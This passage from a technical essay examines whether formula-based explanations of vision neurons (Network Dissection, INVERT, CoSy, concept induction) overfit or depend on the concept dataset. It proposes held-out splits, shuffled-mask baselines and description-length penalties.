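| | IoU without "railing" | IoU with "railing" |
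|---|---|---|
| Search half | 0.188 | 0.190 |
| Test half | 0.188 | 0.162 |

The clause loses about nine times as much on the test half as it gained on the search half. Luck made it barely worth adding on the search half. On the test half, without that luck, it adds 40 pixels on which the neuron almost never fires. A real neuron fires over an area equal to about 111 photographs, so one bad clause would change its score much less. But even small losses should be visible when averaged over 512 neurons.

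The test is less useful for checking a single clause about a rare concept. If a concept appears in only five photographs, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five land in the same half. Even if they split as evenly as possible, each half has only two or three, which is too few to show whether the neuron responds to the concept.

One could also run a separate search on each half of the images and compare the formulas. For neuron 41, two quite different formulas had IoUs only 0.0004 apart. If the two halves produced different best formulas, readers would know not to rely on either.

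### Has anyone done this?

Mu and Andreas do not describe testing their formulas on data held out from the search. They used 10,000 sentence pairs from a validation set, which the sentence network was not trained on, but they searched and scored on all of them. Makinwa and colleagues also searched and scored on a single set of images. Neither study can show how much of the gain in IoU would remain on new data, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested this for formulas chosen by IoU.

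The four reviewers of Mu and Andreas's paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, did not ask for held-out scores either. Such a request might have settled the question in 2020. One reviewer listed the plot of IoU against formula length among the paper's strengths, as a good way to measure how effective the formulas were. The same reviewer asked how often neurons share a formula, and Mu and Andreas agreed to add that analysis to the supplement.

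The test would also be quick to run. With MMESH, the faster version of beam search, a three-concept search takes under two minutes per neuron, so searching both halves for all 512 neurons would take about a day and a half on one machine. Researchers who describe neurons with weighted sums of concepts already score their explanations on unseen inputs.

### What theory can rule out

Even without the experiment, statistical learning theory can bound how much a search overstates a formula's fit. Suppose each formula has an error between 0 and 1 on every image, such as the share of pixels where the formula and the neuron disagree. For one formula fixed in advance, the chance that its average error on $m$ random images is more than $\varepsilon$ below its true average is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality.

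A search over $|H|$ formulas has $|H|$ chances to find one that looks better than it is, so the chance that any of them misleads by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $|H|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, no formula's true error exceeds its measured error by more than $\varepsilon$. The table uses the formula counts from La Rosa and Gilpin's expression, 1,105 concepts and $\delta = 0.05$:

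| Maximum length | Possible formulas | Ceiling with 22,210 images | Ceiling with half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 5 × 10^34 | 0.043 | 0.061 |

Beam search scores only about 67,000 formulas up to length 3, but we cannot use that number for $|H|$. The images affect which formulas the search scores, so $|H|$ has to count every formula it might have scored.

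The ceiling less than doubles between formula lengths 3 and 10, even though the number of formulas grows by a factor of about 4 × 10^24. So a huge number of possible formulas does not by itself prove serious overfitting.

The bound can't rule it out either, because these neurons fire so rarely. A formula that is never true disagrees with a neuron only on the 0.5% of pixels where the neuron fires, so its average error is 0.005. A formula that covers as many pixels as the neuron and has an IoU of 0.1 disagrees with it on about 0.8% of pixels. The formula that is never true therefore has the lower error, and both errors are below the lowest ceiling in the table. Lowering the ceiling for three concepts to 0.005 would take more than 500,000 images.

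The bound also doesn't apply directly to IoU, because it limits an error averaged over images, whereas IoU is a ratio of two totals over the whole dataset. We could measure the error only on the more informative photographs, where the neuron fires, but there are fewer of them, so the bound would be looser. With 1,000 such photographs, it would be 0.11 at length 3 and 0.20 at length 10. These are worst cases, and the actual overfitting could be far smaller.

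### Does a significance test help?

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduced a method called INVERT that gives each formula a p-value. It first averages a neuron's activation map to get one number per image, so it needs labels only for whole images and not for pixels. A beam search then combines labels with AND, OR and NOT, and picks the formula with the highest AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in Gupta and Kumar's work:

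$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{other}}) < f(x_{\text{match}})\big)$$

This is the probability that a random image matching the formula activates the neuron $f$ more strongly than a random image that does not match it.

The AUC is equivalent to the statistic used in the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the formula had nothing to do with the neuron. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

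The p-value is valid only if the formula was chosen without using the activations it is tested on. INVERT chooses the formula and tests it on the same images, and Bykov and colleagues describe no correction for the search. Their main experiments use 1,473 labels for ImageNet photographs. If a neuron were unrelated to all the labels, about 74 would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and the search would return the best one.

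A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.00003 for single labels and, by a rough count of the possible formulas, to about 5 × 10^−13 for three-concept formulas. Many of INVERT's formulas would probably meet even the lower threshold. For neuron 88 of a ResNet-18, INVERT returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each, so the formula matches 150 images. The AUC of an unrelated formula that matches $n$ images varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{12n}$, which is 0.024 here. The AUC of 0.96 is about 19 standard deviations above chance.

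The more serious problem is that the test applies to the whole formula. Suppose "recreational vehicle" alone has an AUC of 0.98, and we add a second class of 50 images that the neuron ranks no better than chance. The combined AUC is about 0.74, which is still more than eight standard deviations above 0.5, so the p-value is tiny even though half of the formula is wrong. A test of the second class would have to use only the images that class adds.

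### Longer formulas that match almost nothing

Bykov and colleagues also ran INVERT on the ADE20K images and compared it with Mu and Andreas's method. These are the averages for the last convolutional layers of ResNet-18:

| Length | AUC, chosen by AUC | IoU, chosen by AUC | AUC, chosen by IoU | IoU, chosen by IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.006 | 0.837 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.831 | 0.076 |
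| 3 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.818 | 0.085 |

When the search maximises AUC, adding one concept raises the average AUC from good to almost perfect, while the overlap with the neuron's strongest activations falls to almost nothing. This looks like overfitting. A formula can easily reach an AUC of 0.997 if AND narrows it until it matches only one or two photographs that happen to activate the neuron strongly. This explanation is a guess, because Bykov and colleagues do not report how many photographs these formulas match.

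Their ImageNet results support it. Each ImageNet image belongs to one class, and each class has 50 images, so no formula can pick out just a few images from a class. Neurons generally reached their highest AUC with a single class, and longer formulas helped only when the search required each formula to cover a minimum number of images.

That minimum is a useful safeguard. For neuron 88, raising it changes the formula from three kinds of large vehicle to "recreational vehicle OR truck", excluding pickups. Raising it again changes the formula to public transport and motor vehicles, excluding cars. The AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.92 and then 0.82, but the formula is based on more images each time. Makinwa and colleagues required at least five samples for each concept, but an AND of two concepts can still match a single photograph. A search that maximises IoU could also set a minimum for the whole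 formula.

When the search maximises IoU, IoU rises as the formulas grow, but AUC falls slightly. As with detection accuracy, this is only weak evidence of overfitting, because adding a real but less reliable trigger with OR would also lower the AUC.

### Do labels transfer to new images?

Single labels can hold up well on another dataset. Bykov and colleagues matched 46 classes from the image dataset Caltech101 to their closest ImageNet labels. For each label, they picked the neuron that matched it best and used its activation to recognise the Caltech class, without training on Caltech images. Across four networks, this classified between 40% and 63% of the images correctly, compared with about 2% for guessing and 92% to 98% for classifiers trained on Caltech101. These were the best neurons for each label, and a label chosen for an ordinary neuron would probably transfer less well.

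Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, created new images for each explanation instead of collecting them. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the explanation to a text-to-image model and generate 50 pictures of it.
2. Measure the neuron's average activation on those pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two groups, using either AUC or the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation of the control group.

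They first checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each neuron stands for one class. The correct label had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in all four networks, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels. The neurons responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to real ones, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

Kopf and colleagues then tested explanations for 50 random neurons near the end of each network. They compared INVERT with CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words using a separate image-text model, and MILAN, which writes short descriptions of the regions that excite a neuron. The numbers are average AUCs:

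| Network and training data | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

INVERT's labels mostly still fit on data the search did not see, which is good evidence that a search over annotated images can find a real relationship between a neuron and its label. Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT may have an advantage because its search maximises AUC. On their second measure, CLIP-Dissect did better for the convolutional networks.

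But Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT to single labels and did not test Mu and Andreas's method. Their results therefore don't show whether the extra fit from a second or third concept holds on data the search did not see.

Their approach could be extended to formulas by testing each clause separately. For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", a researcher could generate green lakes, green rivers and blue lakes, and check that the neuron responds to the first two and much less to the third. This would catch a clause like "OR railing". It would miss a description that is too narrow, because the generated images show only what the description mentions. In the pets example, "dog" would pass even though the neuron also fires for cats.

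### Two-concept labels on fresh photographs

Work on concept induction comes closer to testing formulas. It uses automated reasoning and a large hierarchy of concepts to find a label that separates images that activate a neuron from images that do not. Some of the labels join two concepts with AND.

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) tested such labels by searching Google Images for them. For a two-concept label like "mountain, bushes", the search results had to match both words. It confirmed labels for 20 neurons with concept induction, 8 with CLIP-Dissect and 27 with the language model GPT-4. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tested a neuron labelled "cross walk" and found a difference between matching and other images that would almost never arise by chance (p < 0.00001).

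*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applies the same approach to a layer of 64 neurons. It retrieves up to 100 images per label and tests the label on 80% of them, confirming it only if at least 80% of those images activate the neuron. It keeps the other 20% for a Mann–Whitney test. Those images play no part in choosing or confirming the label, so the p-value avoids the selection problem in INVERT.

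*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) also reports how often other images activate the same neurons:

| Neuron | Label | Matching images that activate it | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | snowy mountain | 95% | 54% |
| 7 | sky and snowy mountain | 95% | 39% |
| 9 | fence and central | 100% | 62% |
| 12 | coffee and bouquet | 95% | 55% |
| 16 | skyscraper and building | 95% | 46% |

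All five labels pass the test on fresh images, and two-concept labels do as well as single-concept ones. But the test does not show that both concepts matter. Most photographs of snowy mountains include some sky, so "sky and snowy mountain" could pass even if the sky made no difference to the neuron. Testing the neuron on pictures of snowy mountains without sky would show whether the sky matters.

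The last column also shows that the test is fairly easy to pass. Neuron 9 responds to 62% of the images for other labels, so a label needs to be only slightly better than an arbitrary one to reach 80%. This would explain how a label as odd as "fence and central" was confirmed. The neurons respond more strongly to matching images, but the labels leave out most of what activates them.

### Rules that failed on held-out data

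As reported earlier, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found a rule for 79% of 150 randomly chosen neurons, and 26% passed a held-out test. Each input was a single token (a word or a fragment of one). For each neuron, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 received 30 tokens that activated the neuron and 30 that did not, then wrote a rule of at most 20 words or answered that there was no clear pattern. The two groups of tokens had similar lengths and frequencies, so a rule could not succeed just by separating long words from short ones.

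In a separate query, the language model received only the rule and picked the held-out tokens that satisfied it. A rule passed if its balanced accuracy was at least 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating tokens that satisfy the rule and the share of other tokens that don't. About two-thirds of the rules failed.

Not every failure is overfitting. A rule can correctly describe the tokens a neuron most typically responds to and still miss too many others. The language model also tends to generalise too far from a few striking examples. It wrote one rule per neuron, whereas beam search compares thousands of formulas, so the failure rate for searched formulas could be higher or lower.

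The same study shows that a held-out test can overstate how well a rule fits if the test's sample is unrealistic. One rule for a neuron that roughly detects the letter "b" had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample contained equal numbers of tokens from each group, while most tokens in the vocabulary do not activate the neuron.

An example with invented numbers shows the same drop. Suppose a neuron fires on 6,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule matches 95% of those and 10% of the rest.

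| Test sample | Activating tokens accepted | Other tokens accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 of each kind | 5,700 | 600 | 0.93 |
| All 100,000 tokens | 5,700 | 9,400 | 0.54 |

The rule's accuracy on each kind of token is the same in both rows, but in the whole vocabulary it makes more false matches than correct ones. For an image neuron that fires at 0.5% of positions, the same rule would have an F1 of about 0.09. AUC has this weakness too, because it does not depend on how common the matching images are. A held-out test of formulas should therefore compute IoU on the full test half, without balancing it.

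For each of 120 pairs of neurons that often fire together, the study also described the tokens on which both fired. For 37 pairs, the description had an F1 above 0.7 on held-out tokens. A language model judged whether the shared tokens captured what the two neurons had in common. It answered yes for 38% of those 37 pairs and 37% of the others, so its judgement did not predict which descriptions would hold up. People may judge better, but Mu and Andreas's finding that 69% of neurons had learned meaningful combinations rests on similar judgements made by eye, without a held-out check.

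### Searching shuffled data

The randomisation testing that Jensen and Cohen discuss does not require setting any images aside. For neuron formulas, it has four steps:

1. Reassign the neuron's masks to the photographs at random, so that each photograph gets the mask of another one.
2. Run the complete search on the mismatched data and record the best IoU at each length.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 99.
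4. Compare the real scores with the shuffled ones. If the real score is higher than all 99, the p-value is 1 in 100.

The comparison with shuffled scores accounts for the search because each of those scores is also the best of thousands. Comparing the chosen formula with a random one would not account for it. Bykov and colleagues used random labels as the comparison for the output neurons of an object detector, where the correct labels had a mean IoU of 0.84 and random labels 0.008. This shows that IoU can be used to tell correct labels from random ones, but a search would never return a random label.

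Shuffling has to keep each mask intact, because shuffling individual pixels would remove the clustering that makes chance matches likely. The baseline would then be too low, and real formulas would look better than they should. An untrained network is another baseline, though the search often gives its neurons default labels, such as unions of colours.

Testing whether a longer formula is justified takes more care, because complete shuffling removes the neuron's link to every concept, including the first. The shuffled IoU therefore starts very low, and a chance match can raise it more easily than it can raise the real neuron's IoU. A fairer test would keep the neuron's link to the existing formula and shuffle only the rest. For example, to test an extra OR clause after "water OR river", we could shuffle the masks among photographs that show neither water nor a river, then search for the best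 addition. If the shuffled data often yield as large a gain as the real data, the real gain is no evidence for the clause.

With MMESH, 99 shuffled searches for three-concept formulas would take about three hours per neuron. They might take longer, because the search discards candidates quickly once it finds a good match, and shuffled data is less likely to contain one.

### Making each concept pay for itself

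A description-length penalty addresses overfitting during the search. It treats an explanation as a message about where the neuron fires, made up of the formula and any details the formula does not predict. A longer formula is worth using only if it saves more bits in the details than its extra length adds.

Adding a concept to a formula means choosing one of three operators and one of about 1,104 remaining concepts, which takes $\log_2(3 \times 1{,}104) \approx 11.7$ bits to specify. IoU includes no penalty for these extra bits. The stopping rule that Makinwa and colleagues tried doesn't either, since it accepts any concept that raises detection accuracy, however slightly.

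The railing clause shows how the penalty works and how it can go wrong. Describing which of the 40 railing pixels the neuron fires on takes about 54 bits using its usual firing rate of 0.5%, but only about 27 bits using its rate on those pixels, 7 in 40. The clause therefore shortens the description by 27 bits, which is more than its penalty of 11.7 bits, so the search would accept it.

But those pixels are not independent, because all seven lie in one photograph. If we count each of the four patches of railing as one observation, the neuron fires on one of four, and knowing that rate saves only 4.4 bits, so the search would reject the clause. If the neuron had fired on 7 of 40 patches in separate photographs, the saving would again be 27 bits, and the search would be right to keep the clause. A penalty based on pixel counts would allow nearly every chance match that covers part of a photograph,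 so the penalty has to be based on the number of photographs or patches.

The number of bits needed to add a concept also depends on how many concepts the search could have chosen from. With a list of 100 concepts instead of 1,105, each addition would take about 8.2 bits. For the same neuron and photographs, a clause that saved 10 bits would then be worth adding with the short list but not with the long one.

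## How much of a formula comes from the concept dataset?

Testing a formula on held-out data can catch clauses that fit chance patterns in the half used to search for it. But both halves come from the same dataset, so they have the same annotators, kinds of scene and list of labels. A formula shaped by any of these can pass the test and still reflect the dataset as much as the neuron.

### Concepts that nobody annotated

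The search may have returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" only because nobody had annotated vertical rails. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a similar gap. On ADE20K, the search gave one neuron of ResNet-18 the label "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. The images that activated the neuron suggested shops or shop windows, but ADE20K had no label for either. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search used them and the IoU rose.

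To see how a gap in the concept list affects longer formulas, suppose a neuron responds only to shop windows and fires on 100 pixels (the numbers here are invented).

| Formula | Pixels in formula | Shared with neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| trade name | 40 | 15 | 0.120 |
| trade name OR mannequin | 70 | 27 | 0.189 |
| trade name OR mannequin OR awning | 100 | 35 | 0.212 |
| shop window (no label exists) | 120 | 60 | 0.375 |

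Suppose a neuron responds only to shop windows, but the concept dataset has no label for them. Adding related concepts such as mannequins and awnings to the formula raises its score, and the gains would hold on new photographs because these objects do appear with shop windows. So when scores rise with formula length, the cause may be a concept missing from the dataset, rather than overfitting or a neuron that responds to several things.

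### Clauses that the data never tested

As mentioned earlier, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" ties with the version that La Rosa and Gilpin prefer, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", because the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms. Write $B$, $F$ and $D$ for the masks of ball pits, flowers and dining rooms. Since $B \cap D$ is empty,

$$(B \cup F)\setminus D = (B\setminus D)\cup(F\setminus D) = B\cup(F\setminus D)$$

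The two formulas disagree in only one situation:

| What the pixel shows | First formula | Regrouped formula | In the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower outside a dining room | true | true | yes |
| Flower in a dining room | false | false | yes |
| Ball pit outside a dining room | true | true | yes |
| Ball pit in a dining room | false | true | no |

The regrouped formula also implies that the neuron would fire on a ball pit in a dining room, which is untested. A held-out half of the same collection could not test this, because it would contain no such photograph either. A researcher would have to stage the scene or generate it with a text-to-image model.

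An exclusion that rests on fewer than four photographs is weak evidence. Suppose that a neuron that responds to ball pits fires in 58% of the photographs that show one, the average rate for ResNet-18's neurons and their single labels. Given three such photographs, it would fire in none of them 7% of the time, and given four, 3% of the time. Printing the number of photographs next to each exclusion would be easy and would warn readers about such cases. Each concept in the formula would need its own count, because the many flowers in dining rooms would otherwise hide the absence of ball pits.

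### What the style of annotation favours

Some datasets give each pixel exactly one label, as in the version of ADE20K with 847 concepts that La Rosa and Gilpin used for timing. Joining two different labels with AND always gives an empty mask, and AND NOT never removes anything, so the only useful formulas are lists joined by OR. A neuron explained by "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" on Broden could at best be explained by a list of kinds of water on this dataset, and a reader might wrongly conclude that colour makes no difference to the neuron.

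In Broden, a pixel cannot have two labels of the same kind, such as the objects "car" and "bus". To exclude some of an object's pixels, a formula has to use a colour, a part or a scene. This may be one reason why so many formulas end in "AND NOT" followed by a colour.

Scene labels have a larger influence. Harth, who extended the search with spatial connectors in 2022, counted the scene labels in the three-concept formulas of ResNet-18's 512 neurons. With the usual search, 118 formulas consisted entirely of scene labels and only 52 had none. But neurons whose formulas had three scene labels mostly fired on small parts of a picture, much like those whose formulas had none.

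To reduce the advantage of masks that cover whole pictures, Harth proposed a score called ImRoU, which subtracts part of the overlap that chance would produce within each picture:

$$\mathrm{ImRoU}_r = \frac{\sum_{I}\left(|N\cap M\cap I| - r\,\dfrac{|N\cap I|\,|M\cap I|}{|I|}\right)}{|N\cup M|}$$

Here $N$ is the neuron's mask, $M$ the formula's mask and $I$ one image. Harth then divided the total by the highest value possible for that neuron. If the neuron fires on 14 of an image's 49 cells and the formula covers 21, they would overlap on 14 × 21 / 49 = 6 cells by chance. If the real overlap is 7 and $r$ is 0.75, the value Harth used, the image adds 7 − 0.75 × 6 = 2.5 to the total. With $r = 1$, every scene label would score zero, because a mask that covers the whole image always has the overlap expected by chance.

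| Connectors | Score | Share of labels that are scenes |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, AND NOT | IoU | 58% |
| With spatial connectors | IoU | 42% |
| AND, OR, AND NOT | ImRoU | 14% |
| With spatial connectors | ImRoU | 8% |

Every row used the same neurons and annotated photographs, so whether ResNet-18 appears to recognise places or objects depends heavily on how the score handles labels for whole images.

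### The same neurons with other photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested the effect of changing only the probing dataset. They ran Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, another part of Broden. Both sets had labels for objects and parts. For 123 neurons, the best label passed the 0.04 threshold on both datasets. In the main text, they report that 60 of these neurons received very different labels, but the full list in the appendix contains 69, or 56%.

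Each neuron might respond to two concepts, with one more visible in each dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this because only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 with both of their labels. But this threshold is too strict for rare concepts. A neuron fires at 0.5% of positions, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of them cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the neuron fires on every pixel of it.

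A neuron's label can change just because concepts are more common in one dataset than in another. Neuron 257 was labeled "tent" on ADE20K, with an IoU of 0.042, and "bus" on Pascal, with an IoU of 0.279. The following invented numbers show how this could happen. In both datasets, the example neuron fires on 60% of bus pixels, 20% of tent pixels, and 500 pixels in total.

| Dataset | Concept | Pixels | Shared with neuron | IoU |
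|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bus | 20 | 12 | 0.024 |
| A | tent | 200 | 40 | 0.061 |
| B | bus | 300 | 180 | 0.290 |
| B | tent | 20 | 4 | 0.008 |

The label changes from "tent" to "bus" even though the neuron behaves the same way. Neither label is overfitted, since each would again score highest on new photographs from its own source. In practice, the threshold also changes, because the top 0.5% of activations begins at a different value on each set of photographs.

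The frequency of a concept can differ widely between real datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. The same label can also mean quite different pictures. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE20K's tend to show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same dependence on the concept dataset in another method, which finds a direction in a layer's activations that separates images with a concept from images without it. For 32 fairly common concepts, they compared the directions computed from ADE20K and from Pascal. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Each direction usually recognised the concept well on its own dataset, so poor learning does not explain the mismatch.

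They recommend probing a network with images similar to its training data, and offer a rough way to measure the similarity. They retrained only the network's final layer on the probing images, using the network's original predictions as the targets. The retrained network matched the original predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the network each dataset can explain. The limits concern the network's predictions and don't measure what share of neuron labels is correct.

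A poorly matched dataset can also give a high score to a useless label. La Rosa and Gilpin used pictures from ADE20K to probe a network trained to tell bird species apart. One of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, about twice what neuron 106 reached with ten concepts. They describe such matches as artifacts, since a bird classifier doesn't need to detect pool tables. The neuron may well fire on pool tables every time, in which case the label would pass a held-out test on ADE20K, but a reader would still learn almost nothing from it about how the network recognises birds.

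### Stable averages, unstable labels

La Rosa and colleagues repeated their 2023 study on 50 neurons with Pascal in place of ADE20K. They concluded that their general findings held, while acknowledging that the specific labels depend on the dataset. These are the averages for the top 0.5% of activations:

| Measure | Single label, ADE20K | Single label, Pascal | Three concepts, ADE20K | Three concepts, Pascal |
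|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Activation coverage | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Detection accuracy (pixels) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Sample coverage (photographs) | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

With the Pascal set, mean IoU barely changes, but sample coverage falls by more than half. The set has only colours, objects and parts. Without scene labels, a neuron's firing no longer counts as a match wherever it occurs in the picture, which probably explains much of the fall. Formulas of three concepts still have a higher IoU than single concepts, as we would expect on any dataset.

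A stable mean IoU also says nothing about whether the labels stay the same. It averages the highest score that each neuron reaches, and the highest score can stay the same while a different label reaches it. Four neurons from the list by Ramaswamy and colleagues show how the two come apart:

| Neuron | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | field | 0.050 | bus | 0.051 |
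| 184 | cradle | 0.046 | cat | 0.042 |
| 198 | pool table | 0.064 | ceiling | 0.066 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |

The first three neurons have a mean IoU of 0.053 on both datasets, but each neuron's label differs between the two. Neuron 9 keeps essentially the same label while its score more than doubles. Researchers therefore have to compare labels neuron by neuron to find out whether they are stable. Some labels would change by chance even without a new dataset, so the comparison of two random halves suggested earlier would provide a baseline.

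### Adding words for position

Harth's spatial connectors try to fill gaps in what a formula can express:

- **A WITH B** keeps the parts of A that are in a photograph with B anywhere in it.
- **A CLOSE TO B** keeps the parts of A within about two cells of B.
- **EXPAND(A)** adds neighbouring cells that touch at least three cells of A.

Harth shrank the annotations to the neuron's own 7 × 7 grid instead of enlarging the activations, so a cell here is one position in that grid. The connectors raised the average IoU and ImRoU scores, but the fit remained poor.

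The two new connectors and the expanded version of every concept also give the search more ways to fit by chance. They allow about 22 times as many formulas of three concepts. In the description-length terms used earlier, that adds only 4.5 bits to a formula that already takes about 33, so the number of formulas is less of a worry than WITH, which turns combinations that used to be empty into usable masks. "Bed AND lamp" matches no pixel, since a pixel belongs to one object, but "bed WITH lamp" matches the beds in every photograph that also shows a lamp. If the second object is rare, a WITH formula can match the beds in just two or three photographs. Requiring a minimum number of photographs per formula, as INVERT does, would guard against this.

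EXPAND seems safer, since it mostly corrects for activations that spill over the edge of an object. But it does not count towards formula length, so a three-concept formula with EXPAND has more freedom to fit the neuron's activations than one without it.

Harth also tested two people in place of the search. After practising for 40 minutes on a neuron, each drew by hand where they thought it would fire in 60 new images. They beat the formulas on all four neurons tested, by about 27% on average. One person thought neuron 353 responded to places within reach of a table. The formula for that neuron used no connector for position, because closeness in the picture is a poor guide to what a seated person could reach. Four neurons is a very small sample, but the people were tested on images they had not practised on. Their advantage suggests that the formulas lack useful concepts and relations, and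 that the neurons are more predictable than the formulas suggest.

### Borrowing a hierarchy of concepts

In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu use WordNet to add general concepts missing from the dataset. WordNet is a database that records, for example, that a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal. The mask for "animal" is the union of the masks for all the annotated animals, so nobody has to annotate it separately. These additions raised the number of available object concepts from 672 to 1,177. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched some neuron by IoU were new.

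They assigned single concepts to neurons, but the idea would also affect a search for formulas. With 1.75 times as many concepts, there are about five times as many formulas of length 3. On the other hand, a general concept can replace a long list, and its members are fixed. If 20 kinds of animal have labels, a search can build 1,140 different unions of three, some of which may fit well by luck, whereas there is only one union called "animal". A general concept also covers more photographs than any of its members, so a chance match in one photograph matters less. The risk of overfitting would fall if the search had to use general concepts instead of hand-picked lists, but it rises slightly if the search can use both.

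The WordNet hierarchy can only group regions that annotators have outlined. If cats are the only annotated felines, "cat" and "feline" have identical masks, and no score can distinguish them. WordNet also doesn't help with a visual pattern such as rails, which objects from unrelated branches can share.

Massidda and Bacciu also propose replacing IoU with what amounts to detection accuracy over pixels. They argue that IoU hides the less prominent concepts that activate polysemantic neurons, and their measure matches more concepts to neurons. But it favours tiny concepts, since one that covers ten pixels, all inside one active patch, gets a perfect score. This could undo the protection that general concepts offer.

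### Letting a model do the annotation

La Rosa and Gilpin go furthest, by letting the user choose any concepts at all. Their method has four steps:

1. The user writes a list of concepts, which can be split into groups such as objects, parts and colours.
2. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can outline things described in words, assigns every pixel the most likely concept from each group.
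3. Beam search with MMESH finds the best formula on these masks, with up to three concepts and a beam size of 5.
4. The user can inspect the result, change the list, regenerate the masks for the affected groups and search again.

They compared this with human annotation on all 512 neurons of ResNet-18, using the validation images of ADE20K and the same list of concepts. For each neuron's highest range of activations, the mean IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the model's masks. This small difference does not show that the model's formulas are more accurate, because its masks come from another neural network and their outlines may resemble activation maps more closely than human outlines do.

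The two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their labels for those activations, even though the photographs and the list of concepts were the same and only the source of the masks differed. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same object. Others are errors, as when the model labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet to merge related concepts, reducing the list from 150 to 101, but this could reconcile only 4% of the concepts. Another 8% were pairs like mountain and hill, which appeared together in more than three-quarters of the relevant images.

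They also recruited 100 people to rate explanations for ResNet-18 and the bird network, and excluded three who finished too quickly. Participants saw regions that activated a neuron. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), they rated how many of the named concepts appeared in those regions (alignment), how many had the right level of detail (precision), and how many mattered for the network's task (relevance). A third method used a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary.

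| Network | Source of masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, scenes | People | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | Fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | Open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Bird network | People (ADE20K images) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Bird network | Fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Bird network | Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

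For the scene network, the differences in ratings between human and open-vocabulary masks were not statistically significant. For the bird network, the open vocabulary scored much higher on relevance because it included species and coloured parts. The fixed vocabulary scored higher on alignment because its explanation for every neuron was "bird", which fits every image in a dataset of birds. Each method was rated on different neurons, so the comparison is indirect. The ratings are good evidence that a suitable list of concepts makes explanations more useful, but they don't measure how well a formula predicts a neuron's activity on new images.

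An open vocabulary reduces the problem of missing concepts but doesn't remove it. The segmentation model has to give every pixel a label from the list, so an object with no suitable label gets a wrong one, which makes another concept's mask inaccurate. La Rosa and Gilpin add "background" and "other" to catch such objects, with mixed success. They also noticed that changing the list mainly altered the exclusions (clauses such as "AND NOT car"), because several different exclusions fitted about equally well. They therefore ignored exclusions when they analysed the differences between explanations, and these clauses probably deserve similar caution from readers.

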